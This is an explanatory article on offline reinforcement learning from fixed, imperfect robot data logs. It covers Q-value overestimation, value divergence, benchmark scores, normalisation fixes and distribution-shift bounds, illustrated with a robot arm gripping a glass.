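# Offline reinforcement learning from noisy and suboptimal data: how it fails and whether it is safer for robots

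## Learning a policy from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from a fixed record of past behaviour. The record might hold a year of a warehouse robot's movements, or a few hours of a person steering a robot arm by remote control. A training algorithm uses this log to estimate which actions led to good results, and produces a rule for acting. The system starts using the rule only after training ends. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error. It acts, the algorithm adjusts it based on the result, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. On a physical robot, those trials take time and can break things, which is a large part of why learning from a log is appealing.

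### States, actions, rewards and values

A robot arm has to grip a glass on a table. Several times a second, its controller receives the *state*, which consists of the joint angles, the opening of the gripper and the position of the glass. The controller sends back an *action*, a small movement of the joints and gripper. Each action produces a *reward*, a number the designer assigns to the outcome. In this example, the reward is 1 when the gripper holds the glass firmly, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. A *trajectory* is one whole attempt, from first state to last.

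The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, an arm that secures the glass on its third action earns 0.9², or 0.81, while one that takes until its tenth action earns 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) states the field's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over starting positions and any randomness in the policy and the physical world.

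The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. Anyone who had accurate Q-values would find control easy, since the best move in any state is the one with the highest Q-value. Getting accurate ones is the hard part. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does it from log entries of four items each: a state s, the action a, the reward r, and the next state s′. For each entry the algorithm computes a target,

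r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards that target. The symbol r is the reward in the log entry, and s′ is the state the arm reached. The symbol a′ stands for any action the arm could take next, and "max" selects the highest current Q-value among all of them. The factor γ shrinks that value because it lies one step further off.

Suppose the arm lowers the gripper from above the glass until its fingers are on either side, and the reward is 0. If the current estimates for that state are 1.0 for closing the gripper and 0.2 for backing away, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. An old estimate of 0.5 for the lowering movement then rises towards 0.9, so the movement gets credit for the grip that follows it, even though it received no reward itself.

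The 1.0 in that target is another of the algorithm's own estimates, not data. Training one estimate towards another is called *bootstrapping*. The maximum also includes actions that nobody logged in that state, which leads offline training to overestimate values. The target reduces to r alone only at the true end of an attempt, so a log has to distinguish a real ending from a time limit. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) warn in *Minari*, a library of shared datasets, that confusing the two biases the value estimates.

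Robot movements are continuous, so no program can compare every a′ to find the one with the highest Q-value. Many methods instead train a second network, the policy, to output an action with a high Q-value, and use that action's Q-value in the target in place of the maximum. These are called *actor-critic* methods, where the actor is the policy and the critic is the Q-function.

### Online, off-policy and offline

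Levine and colleagues distinguish three ways of feeding experience to a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *online* learning, the latest policy collects new data, the algorithm uses that data to update the policy, and the cycle repeats. In classic *off-policy* learning, the algorithm trains on a buffer of data from all its earlier policies, and each new policy adds to the buffer. In *offline* learning, a *behaviour policy* (a person, a hand-written controller, an older agent, or a mixture) produces a fixed log, and the learned policy runs only after training has finished.

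In the glass example, the robot practises all night in both of the first two settings. In the offline setting, it can stay switched off while a computer trains a policy on recordings of last month's remote-control sessions.

The software can be identical in the last two cases. Levine and colleagues point out that anyone can turn standard Q-learning into an offline method by loading the log into the buffer and setting the number of new steps to zero. Without new steps, though, the learner can't correct its estimates by testing them. If the Q-value for squeezing hard is too high, an arm that is still practising will squeeze hard, lose the glass, and add the bad result to its data, whereas offline the error remains.

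The older name for this setting is *batch* reinforcement learning. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) defined it as finding a policy as close as possible to optimal from a set of four-item records, in principle without direct contact with the system. Building on Ormoneit and Sen (2002), they studied *fitted Q iteration*, an algorithm that turns the problem into a series of ordinary regressions. The Q-function starts at zero everywhere. In the first round, a regression predicts the immediate reward from state and action. In each later round, the algorithm recomputes every target with the previous round's function and fits again, so the look-ahead grows by one step per round. After one round, only closing the gripper around the glass has any value. After two, lowering the gripper does too, and after three, so does the approach.

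Ernst and colleagues proved that the rounds converge when the regression method averages the targets with fixed weights, but *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the procedure may oscillate in general.

The term "batch" was still in use in 2019, as that title shows. Levine and colleagues dropped it in their 2020 tutorial because it also describes algorithms that consume a batch of data, update, and then collect another. A 2012 survey by Lange and co-authors had used the qualifiers "pure" and "growing" to distinguish the two meanings. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses both "batch" and "offline", and gives a safety reason for learning this way, which is that many real-world problems are too risky for online learning. Levine and colleagues base their case at least as much on scale. Large datasets had transformed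 image and speech recognition, and they wanted the same for decision-making. They grant that trial and error "may in fact be quite feasible" for robot arms, but they worry about how much practice a robot would need before one skill worked in every kitchen.

### The simpler rival

*Behavioural cloning* also learns from a fixed log, but it ignores the rewards. It uses supervised learning to predict the action that the log shows for a given state. It has no Q-values and no bootstrapping, so there are no value estimates to inflate. The clone may be very good if a skilled operator made the log, but if half the operators knocked the glass over, it learns that too. A common refinement is to clone only the tenth of trajectories with the highest returns.

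Offline reinforcement learning has to outperform this to justify the extra effort, and the main argument for it is *stitching*. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) illustrates stitching with a log that contains one route from A to B and another from B to C. An algorithm can combine them into a route from A to C that was never travelled. In the glass task, one recording might show a neat approach and then a bungled grip, and another a clumsy approach and then a firm grip. If both pass through nearly the same state on the way, Q-learning can carry value from the firm grip back to the neat approach. Cloning the best tenth of the recordings does not help here, because neither recording is good as a whole.

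### Four defects of a log

Real logs have several kinds of defects, and papers often call all of them "noisy". Using one word for them is unhelpful because they have different causes, and a method that handles one may fail on another.

A log can accurately record *suboptimal actions*. For example, the operator may always grip the glass by the rim, where it slips half the time.

A log can have *narrow coverage* even when every action in it is excellent. If every session has the glass on the same spot and an expert reaching for it along the same path, the log has no information about a glass ten centimetres to the left. Fu and colleagues trace narrow logs to human demonstrations and hand-written controllers, and report that such data can make value estimates diverge.

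The data can also contain *random variation in actions*, as when an operator's hand trembles or an engineer deliberately adds jitter to the motor commands. The log still holds the commands the motors received and what actually followed. Jitter makes individual actions worse, but it can widen coverage because the learner also sees what happens slightly off the usual path.

*Corrupted records* are log entries that misstate what happened. For example, a camera that has slipped on its mount may record a glass five centimetres from its true position, or a faulty sensor may record a reward of 1 when the gripper is empty. Unlike random jitter, which can help a learner, a false reward teaches it something untrue.

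### Benchmarks and their scores

To compare algorithms, researchers need shared logs and a way to test the resulting policies. A fixed log cannot show how well a new policy would perform, because the new policy will take actions the log does not contain. Most benchmarks therefore pair each dataset with the simulator that generated it. Researchers train the policy on the data alone, then test it in the simulator.

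D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020, is the best-known suite. Its datasets typically hold about a million steps, and many are named after whatever produced the data. The first five labels below apply mainly to simulated walking and hopping robots, and the last two to a simulated hand that opens doors, hammers nails, turns a pen and moves a ball.

| Label | What produced the data |
|---|---|
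| random | a policy with random initial settings and no training |
| medium | a policy whose training the researchers stopped early |
| medium-replay | the whole training run up to the medium level, early blunders included |
| medium-expert | an equal mixture of expert and weaker behaviour |
| expert | a policy after successful training |
| human | a person, with 25 demonstrations per task |
| cloned | half human demonstrations, half runs of a policy that imitates them |

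These labels describe suboptimal actions and narrow coverage quite well, but Fu and colleagues did not include false records among the properties they set out to test.

Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so D4RL converts them to a *normalised score*:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and the reference expert gets 100. On the medium dataset for hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, behavioural cloning earned a raw return of 923.5. The expert's return is 3234.3, and the published figures imply about −20 for random actions. Subtracting the random return from both gives a score of 100 × 943.5 / 3254.3, or 29.0. Scores can exceed 100, as when cloning reached 111.9 on the hopper medium-expert data.

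A score of 100 means different things in different tasks. For the walking robots, it is the performance of an agent trained online. For some maze tasks, it is the performance of the hand-written controller that generated the data. For a simulated kitchen, it is an estimate of the maximum possible, so a score of 47.5 means the agent completed 1.9 of the four chores on average. The score is also an average of returns, so a rare disaster barely changes it unless the reward function penalizes disasters heavily.

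D4RL was still the default benchmark in November 2026, according to Younis and colleagues, although it depends on simulator software that is no longer maintained. They regenerated its tasks on current software and added new walking datasets in three tiers (simple, medium and expert). The medium and expert tiers are not equivalent to D4RL's. Their expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on one robot and 1.49 times on another, so a score of 100, which means matching the expert, requires a higher return. Cloning scores 94.5 on their medium hopper data and 29.0 on D4RL's, though part of that gap may come from reporting the best point in each training run, which inflates the score.

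The main newer suite is OGBench. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, built it for policies that receive a goal and must reach it, and they score the percentage of successful attempts over five goals per task. Their aim was to include, for each type of task, at least one where the best existing method succeeded only 20 to 30 percent of the time. Its maze datasets come in three types:

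- "navigate" holds the journeys of a competent but jittery controller.
- "stitch" holds only short segments, up to eight of which a policy must join to reach the goal.
- "explore" holds near-aimless wandering, with a new random direction every ten steps and heavy jitter on top.

In OGBench, the "play" data for the simulated robot arm come from scripts that move objects around with no particular goal. "Noisy" data means specifically that the script's actions include independent random jitter at each step.

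Standard offline methods can also use OGBench if the experimenter fixes one goal and adds rewards for that goal to the existing log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) does this for a standard set of 50 tasks, half of them robot-arm manipulation.

D4RL's hopper results show how much soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, depends on practice. Its score after training in the simulator defines 100 on the benchmark's scale. When Fu and colleagues trained it only on the medium log, with no practice, it scored 0.8, while cloning, which ignores every reward in that log, scored 29.0.

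## Why value estimates inflate without new data

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared several critics' predicted returns with the returns their policies earned, using the medium hopper log on which soft actor-critic scored 0.8. One critic took the lower of two networks' estimates, a standard safeguard that soft actor-critic also uses. It still overestimated its policy's return by about 26 trillion, while an expert hopper earns about 3,234 in a whole run.

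The inflation comes from how Q-learning computes its targets, since the log contained no false numbers. It begins with an action that is not in the log.

### One hard squeeze

The robot arm has lowered its gripper until the fingers are on either side of the glass. In the log, operators always close the gripper gently at this point, and a good grip earns a reward of 1. Suppose a hard squeeze would shatter the glass, for which the designer set a reward of −10.

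A neural network outputs a Q-value for any action, logged or not. Training fits its outputs to the targets for the logged actions, so the output for the hard squeeze changes only as a side effect. If the firmer of the gentle grips held the glass more often, the fitted Q-values rise with force, and the network may well output 3 at full force.

The maximum in the target then selects 3 over 1, regardless of which value is supported by data. The lowering movement gets a target of 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, when the correct value is 0.9. One step earlier, the approach gets 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43 instead of 0.81. A policy that follows these values squeezes hard, so its return from the lowering movement onward is 0.9 × (−10) = −9 instead of the predicted 2.7.

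The training error can be zero despite this inflation, because the lowering movement and the approach are both in the log and the network can fit 2.7 and 2.43 perfectly. An engineer might still notice, because no attempt in this task can earn more than 1. A smaller mistake would be harder to catch. If the only logged grip were the rim grip, which slips half the time and is worth 0.5, a guess of 0.9 for the hard squeeze would be the maximum and would look plausible because it is below 1.

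Value estimates can inflate even when their errors have no upward bias. If ten unlogged actions are all truly worth 0 and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average error is zero. But the largest of the ten is about 0.8 on average, and the target uses the largest. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named the underlying problem *extrapolation error*, in which the network assigns unrealistic values to states and actions that the data do not cover. The paper points out that this error has no built-in direction, but maximisation turns it into persistent overestimation.

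Actor-critic methods have the same problem without taking an explicit maximum, because training moves the policy up the slope of the Q-function towards overrated actions. *SMAC* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which overestimates for unlogged actions raise the targets, and the raised values push the policy further towards those actions.

Only the actions are unfamiliar during training, because every next state s′ in a target comes from the log, as Kumar and colleagues note in the 2020 paper. The robot can still reach unseen states after deployment, but that is a separate problem.

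### Why practice corrects the same mistake

An arm that is still practising would try the action valued at 3 and receive a reward of −10. If the algorithm moves its estimate halfway to the observed result, one update lowers the value from 3 to −3.5. The gentle grip then has the highest estimated value again, and the target for the lowering movement returns to 0.9.

Overestimation can even help this learner. The arm broke one glass by trying the hard squeeze, but if the squeeze had been an excellent grip, the arm would have discovered that in the same way. Researchers deliberately use overestimation to encourage exploration, a strategy called "optimism in the face of uncertainty", and Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that extrapolation error may produce some of this exploration on its own.

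In offline training, the estimate of 3 stays because no new action and reward arrive to correct it (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

### How large the error can get

The grip ends the attempt, so the error in the example passes back through a few steps and is multiplied by 0.9 at each. In many tasks, though, the robot returns to the same states, so an error in a state's value can pass back to that state and add to itself.

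Take the simplest case, an arm that hovers in place. The logged action is to keep still, which earns 0 and leads back to the same state. Its true value is 0. Suppose the network always puts some unlogged action, say a small jerk to the left, exactly 0.5 above the logged one. Write Q for the logged value. Each round of training sets

Q ← 0 + 0.9 × (Q + 0.5)

Starting from 0, the value rises to 0.45, then 0.855, and settles at 4.5, where the two sides are equal. The repeated updates multiply the error of 0.5 by γ / (1 − γ), which is 9 here. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for long tasks, the multiplier is 99, and the same error would inflate the value to 49.5.

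Now suppose the gap widens as the values rise, so that the network puts the unlogged action at 1.2 times the logged value plus 0.5. Each round becomes

Q ← 0.9 × (1.2 Q + 0.5) = 1.08 Q + 0.45

There is no longer a level at which the value settles. Every round multiplies the existing error by 1.08 and adds to it.

| Rounds of training | Unlogged action 0.5 higher | Unlogged action 1.2 times as high, plus 0.5 |
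|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 6.52 |
| 50 | 4.48 | 258 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 12,368 |
| 200 | 4.50 | about 27 million |

The value grows without bound because 0.9 × 1.2 is greater than 1. With γ = 0.8, the product is 0.96, and the value would settle at 10, which is badly wrong but finite.

Estimates can grow this way only if a network or some other function ties the values of different actions together. In a table with one entry per state and action, the entry for an unlogged action never changes. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in this case, Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values of an altered problem, in which every unlogged action ends the attempt and gives a reward equal to its initial table entry. If the entry for the hard squeeze started at 3, it stays at 3, which is enough to ruin the policy even though the estimate doesn't grow.

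The *deadly triad* is the dangerous combination of function approximation (a network instead of a table), bootstrapping, and training on data from another policy.

### The error recursion

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the accumulation into one line. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error after round k, meaning the distance between the estimate and the true optimal Q-value. Let δₖ(s, a) be the fresh error of that round, meaning the distance between the new estimate and the exact target it should have matched. Then

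ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and E averages over the possible next states s′. The total error is at most the fresh error plus the discounted worst error from the round before.

The hard squeeze has an estimated value of 3 and a true value of −10, so its error is 13. The recursion therefore allows an error of up to 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 for the lowering movement, even if the network fits its target exactly. The actual error there is 1.8, so the formula gives only an upper bound, which is often loose.

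It does explain why supervised learning avoids this problem. If fresh errors stayed below 0.1 for every state and action, the total error could never exceed 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. But training directly reduces fresh errors only where there are data, so Kumar and colleagues expect them to be high for actions missing from the log, and the maximum includes those actions.

Zhang and colleagues derive a similar relation as an equation, in which the error at one action is the sum of three terms. The first covers rewards and appears when the log misrepresents what follows an action, the second covers the mismatch in next states and chosen actions, and the third is the discounted error at the next action. The structure closely matches the 2019 analyses, but the equation also shows that unlogged actions are not the only source of error.

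### Absent data, model bias and training mismatch

Fujimoto and colleagues had already listed the sources in 2019, and each has its own cure.

*Absent data* is the problem with the hard squeeze. Its value estimate depends on how much similar data there is and how the network extrapolates from it, so the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. Only recordings of hard squeezes would fix it, no matter how many gentle grips the dataset contains.

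*Model bias* affects actions that are in the log. If the world is partly random, a few records may give a false picture of an action's results. If the rim grip appears twice and the glass happens to hold both times, the log implies a value of 1, when the true value is 0.5. More records of the same grip would remove this error.

*Training mismatch* can occur even with enough data. The algorithm samples log entries uniformly, so the critic fits best where the log has the most entries. If 99 percent of the entries show the arm travelling across the table and 1 percent show it near the glass, the critic may be inaccurate near the glass, and a policy that goes straight there will spend much of its time where the estimates are worst. Giving the rare entries more weight can help, but Fujimoto and colleagues note that the estimates can still be poor when the log lacks the actions the policy prefers.

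### Three logs from one hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much damage this does. They used DDPG, an early actor-critic algorithm, on the simulated hopper. In each experiment, one DDPG agent produced the data by acting in the simulator, and a second agent learned from that data without ever acting.

In the *final buffer* experiment, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, and the second agent then learned from all the data the first had recorded. This dataset was large and varied by design, but the second agent's value estimates were still highly unstable, and its performance suffered.

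In the *imitation* experiment, the second agent trained on a million steps from a fully trained expert. It soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn the task despite the expert data.

The *concurrent* experiment is the most informative. Both agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm, on the same growing set of data. They had different random starting points, and only one agent's actions went into the data. That agent learned normally, and its value estimates stayed stable. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

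Poor data quality is an unlikely explanation for the passive agent's failure, because the successful agent used the same data. The passive agent had no record of its own mistakes. When the passive agent's critic overrated an action, the successful agent had no reason to try it.

DDPG has a single critic and no protection against overestimation, but estimates can also inflate in critics with such protection, including the one that produced the 26 trillion on the hopper log. When Kumar and colleagues took the minimum over more networks in 2020, the excess on that log was about 438 million with four networks, 1.1 trillion with ten and 885,000 with twenty. Taking the minimum removes errors that differ between networks. It does little when all the networks' estimates slope the same way beyond the data, as they often will when the networks train on the same log towards the same inflated targets.

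### More expert data did not help

Collecting more than a million steps of the same kind of data would not necessarily correct the inflated values. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size in 2019 by training soft actor-critic on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative while the predicted values were enormous, and additional samples did not close the gap. Ordinary overfitting shrinks as the dataset grows, but here the extra samples were more of the same expert running and contained no information about the actions the critic was overrating.

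The same group also trained an unmodified online algorithm on data from a random policy, and the algorithm often did fairly well. A random policy tries every action with equal probability, so its data covers the full range of actions, whereas the expert log, in the group's words, "does not illustrate mistakes".

The table shows the same pattern in normalised D4RL scores for soft actor-critic and behavioural cloning on each log. Kumar and colleagues listed these scores in 2020, based on runs by Fu and colleagues.

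| Log | HalfCheetah: SAC / cloning | Hopper: SAC / cloning | Walker2d: SAC / cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 30.5 / 2.1 | 11.3 / 9.8 | 4.1 / 1.6 |
| medium | −4.3 / 36.1 | 0.8 / 29.0 | 0.9 / 6.6 |
| expert | −1.9 / 107.0 | 0.7 / 109.0 | −0.3 / 125.7 |
| random and expert mixed | 53.0 / 1.3 | 5.6 / 10.1 | 0.8 / 0.7 |

On the expert HalfCheetah log, soft actor-critic scored −1.9, slightly worse than acting at random, while cloning scored 107.0. On the random log, soft actor-critic outscored cloning. Its best result in the table was 53.0, on the mixed log, presumably because the random half contained behavior missing from the expert half.

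That last result holds only for HalfCheetah. On the other two robots, soft actor-critic scored below 12 on every log in the table, so broad coverage is not enough to produce a good score. Poor scores on random data are weaker evidence, since the data may contain very little good walking to learn from. Poor scores on expert data are harder to blame on the data, because those logs contain everything needed to learn a good policy.

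### When the values diverge

In the hovering arm example, the value could either settle too high or grow without limit. The outcome in a real network depends on how strongly its outputs move together, and several groups have worked out the condition.

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this process *self-excitation*. One set of weights produces all the Q-values, so a training step that raises the value of a logged action also shifts the value of the highest-valued next action, which shifts the target. In the diverging example, raising the logged value by 1 raises the unlogged one by 1.2 and the target by 1.08, so the gap between the estimate and its target grows.

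For a full log, the analysis replaces these numbers with a matrix,

A = γ G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

Here X is the set of logged state-action pairs, and X* contains each next state paired with the action that currently has the highest Q-value there. Each entry of G measures how much a training step on one pair changes the value of another. If any eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, the errors grow. The hovering arm example has only one pair, so A is a single number, 0.9 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.08.

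Yue and colleagues tested the condition on D4RL tasks by varying γ. The runs with a positive largest eigenvalue were the ones in which predicted values passed a million, and larger γ made this more likely. In one test with plain gradient descent and a two-layer network, they fitted a line to the inverse of the error between steps 450 and 500. The line reached zero at step 605, where the run broke down. The theory gives slower growth with Adam, the optimiser most researchers use, and the values of a three-layer network grew roughly with the cube of the number of steps. The steady 8 percent per round in the table above is therefore a simplification, and the values of real critics can grow faster or more slowly.

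They also observed that the actions with the highest Q-values drifted to the edge of the permitted range, which for the gripper would be maximum force. This is consistent with a network extending a trend past its data. However, they had no explanation for why training settles into this steady pattern, and their proof assumes that it does. The analysis also leaves out policy constraints and the slowly updated copy of the critic that most software uses to compute targets.

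In *AdamO*, Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026) derive a condition that includes Adam's momentum and its separate step size for each weight. They write the updates as repeated multiplication by a matrix. The error dies out if and only if the matrix's *spectral radius*, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The spectral radius corresponds to 0.9 × 1.2 in the example. They present this as the first such condition for Adam, which seems slightly overstated because the 2023 paper also has a theorem for Adam. For small steps, the two conditions are much the same. Both are local results, valid once the network's responses and preferred actions have stopped changing.

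The demonstration used TD3+BC, an offline method that keeps its policy near the logged actions. On a walking log that mixed expert and weaker data, the radius stayed below 1 and training was stable. On the 25 human demonstrations of pen-twirling, it rose above 1 and the critic's loss exploded. Keeping the policy near the data evidently doesn't guarantee stable values when the log is as small and narrow as that one.

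*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links instability to distance from the logged actions. A critic's average squared error cannot fall below the variance of its targets. As the policy's next actions move away from the logged ones, this variance increases by an amount that grows with the square of the distance. This requires the Q-function to slope in the relevant directions, as it normally does during training.

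Practice does not always correct inflated values. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained soft actor-critic online, with fresh data at every step but four training updates per step instead of the usual one. Of 64 runs on a simulated walker that differed only in their random seeds, 31 diverged within 80,000 steps. New data can correct errors only if it arrives fast enough relative to the updates that amplify those errors. Offline training is the extreme case, because it can run any number of updates with no new data.

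The experiment was a deliberate stress test, using critics that were 2,048 units wide and had no normalisation. Standard critics with 256 units kept values bounded on the same robot even at sixteen updates per step, at least over 40,000 steps. The most practical finding is that Q-value growth in the first 15,000 steps predicted which runs would diverge sooner, ranking 78 percent of comparable pairs correctly on the walker and 98 percent on a four-legged robot. The paper does not test whether the same warning works on a fixed log.

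### What layer normalisation changes

Changing the network's design helps prevent divergence, as expected if divergence depends on how the network extends its values beyond the data. The most common change is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a layer, separately for each input, so that their overall size stays fixed. The Q-value is a weighted sum of such signals. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that this sum cannot exceed a limit set by the size of the weights, however extreme the action. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) describes a related design from 2024 that projects the signals from the last hidden layer onto a ball of radius 1 for the same purpose.

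In 2023, Yue and colleagues recommended layer normalisation based on their eigenvalue analysis. They report that it let offline methods learn from 1 percent of a dataset's transitions, where all the earlier methods they tried had failed. They also argue that it is less restrictive than keeping the policy close to the logged behaviour, because it does not force the policy to repeat mediocre actions.

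In a more recent study, Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of walkers with matching seeds, using layer normalisation in the critic for one walker in each pair. Seventeen runs diverged, all of them without layer normalisation, but the normalised runs ended with a lower median return. Stable value estimates clearly do not guarantee a good policy, though the drop in return may be smaller in other settings, since this was online training with oversized critics.

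The kind of normalisation also matters. *Batch normalisation* rescales signals using averages over a batch of stored examples, whose actions may look quite different from the policy's own. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) found that using batch averages at the wrong stage of the critic's computation made Q-values more biased and more erratic, and produced much worse policies. Its explanation is that averages from the buffer hide how far the policy has moved.

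Qiao and colleagues change the optimiser instead. Their optimiser, AdamO, pushes each layer's weight matrix towards orthogonality, so that the layer stretches signals more evenly. They report more stable training and higher returns for a range of offline methods.

None of these changes gives the critic any information about a hard squeeze. A normalised network can keep every value between −10 and 10 and still assign 3 to the hard squeeze and 1 to the gentle grip, so the policy chooses the hard squeeze and breaks the glass. Methods such as BCQ, BEAR and CQL therefore restrict which actions the policy may choose or lower the values of unfamiliar ones.

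## How a deployed policy drifts into unfamiliar states

The hard squeeze whose value was overestimated is an unlogged action in a logged state. Once the policy controls the arm, the arm can also reach positions that are not in the log. Levine and colleagues classify both problems as distribution shift, but *action shift* corrupts the targets during training, while *state shift* appears only after deployment.

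Suppose operators always reached for the glass along the same path. The learned policy copies them closely, but each movement is slightly off, and after twenty steps the gripper is a centimetre to the left of any logged position. The network extrapolates its next movement from the logged path, and that movement is probably less accurate than the earlier ones. The gripper drifts two centimetres off, then five. This can happen even if every Q-value on the logged path is exactly right.

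### How small mistakes add up

Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect of this drift with two bounds that Ross and co-authors published in 2011. Both bound the number of mistakes in an attempt of H steps, where a mistake is a step on which the policy's action differs from the optimal one. They assume favorable training conditions, in which every training state comes with the correct action, so the policy can be learned without rewards or Q-values that might be overestimated. Supervised learning then produces a policy that errs with probability ε on states like those it trained on.

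If training uses only logged states, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes is

C + H²ε

where C is a constant. In the alternative procedure, called DAgger, the learner's own policy runs, an expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and training uses those states. The guarantee then improves to

C + Hε

When ε = 0.001, the policy errs once in a thousand steps on familiar states. With H = 100 and ignoring C, the first bound allows ten wrong moves per attempt, while the second allows one wrong move in ten attempts.

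The extra factor of H appears because a mistake can take the arm to a state where the error rate ε no longer applies. In the extreme case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent, and an attempt with a mistake contains about 51 wrong steps on average. That gives 4.9 expected mistakes per attempt, about half the bound. If the arm instead recovered after every mistake, the expected number would be 0.1.

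The H² bound is a worst case, since it assumes nothing about the policy's accuracy away from the logged states. The policy can make far fewer mistakes than the bound allows if the network generalises well or if the arm naturally drifts back to the path. The bounds count every mistake equally, whether the gripper is slightly off or drops the glass. They describe cloning from perfect labels, and Levine and colleagues present them as a warning for offline reinforcement learning, which has no such labels. The better bound cannot be achieved offline, because it requires running the policy to find out which states it visits.

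Keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy limits the drift. If the KL divergence (a standard measure of difference) between the two policies' action probabilities is at most D, the difference between the states they visit is at most of order D/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, that multiplies D by 10,000, and Levine and colleagues call the bound very loose. A policy that stays close to a clumsy operator's behaviour will also be clumsy.

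### Measuring coverage

Whether drift matters depends on what the log contains around the path. Theorists measure this with the *coverage coefficient*, also called the concentrability coefficient. For each state and action, they divide the probability that a policy gets there by the probability of that pair in the data. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, define it over every possible policy π and every time step h:

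C = max Pπ(sₕ = s, aₕ = a) / μ(s, a)

The numerator is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The denominator μ(s, a) is the probability of drawing that pair from the data. If a policy grips the glass from the side with probability 0.1 at step 30, and side grips make up 0.001 of the data, the ratio is 100. If the data contain no side grips, the ratio is infinite.

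Requiring the data to cover every policy is severe, because that includes policies that smash the glass. In a world with no randomness and a fixed starting position, every reachable state-action pair has some policy that is certain to reach it. A coefficient of 16 then means that each pair makes up at least a sixteenth of the data, so there can be at most 16 reachable pairs.

A weaker requirement is to cover one good policy. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use this version. Leaving out the goal, which they treat as a third input, it is

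κ = max d*(s, a) / dβ(s, a)

where d* is the share of time that the optimal policy spends on a pair, with later steps counting for less, and dβ is the same share for the behaviour policy. A log from a perfect expert has κ = 1, the best possible value, while its coefficient over every policy is infinite if the expert never squeezes hard.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wibault and colleagues give an error bound proportional to the square root of κ / ((1 − γ)³N), where N is the number of log entries. Keeping the same bound takes 100 times as much data if κ is 100 times larger, and 1,000 times as much if γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

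Covering one good policy helps only if the algorithm stays near that policy, which soft actor-critic did not do on the expert HalfCheetah log.

### Why good coverage can still fail

Supervised learning normally works when the dataset is varied, the model can represent the right answer, and there is a reasonable amount of data. Two theoretical papers showed that these conditions do not, in general, guarantee success in offline reinforcement learning.

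*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies Q-functions that are weighted sums of d known features, such as the gripper's distance from the glass. It assumes that every policy's Q-function has exactly this form. It also assumes that the data vary as evenly as possible across all directions in feature space, so the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is 1/d, its maximum. For a one-step task, ordinary least squares would recover the weights from a modest amount of data.

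In the worst case, any algorithm provably needs on the order of (d/2)^H log entries to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in the task. With ten features and 20 steps, this is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, up to a constant factor. Errors in the estimated rewards or transitions can multiply at every step. The worst-case example has only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H, so the difficulty doesn't come from a huge state space. The same lower bound applies to finding a near-optimal policy.

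Wang and colleagues say the problem can be avoided with data close to what the evaluated policy would produce, or with much stronger assumptions about the features. Their coverage condition has a weakness because data can vary in every feature direction and still miss the states and actions a policy visits. The problem might therefore come from gaps in the data.

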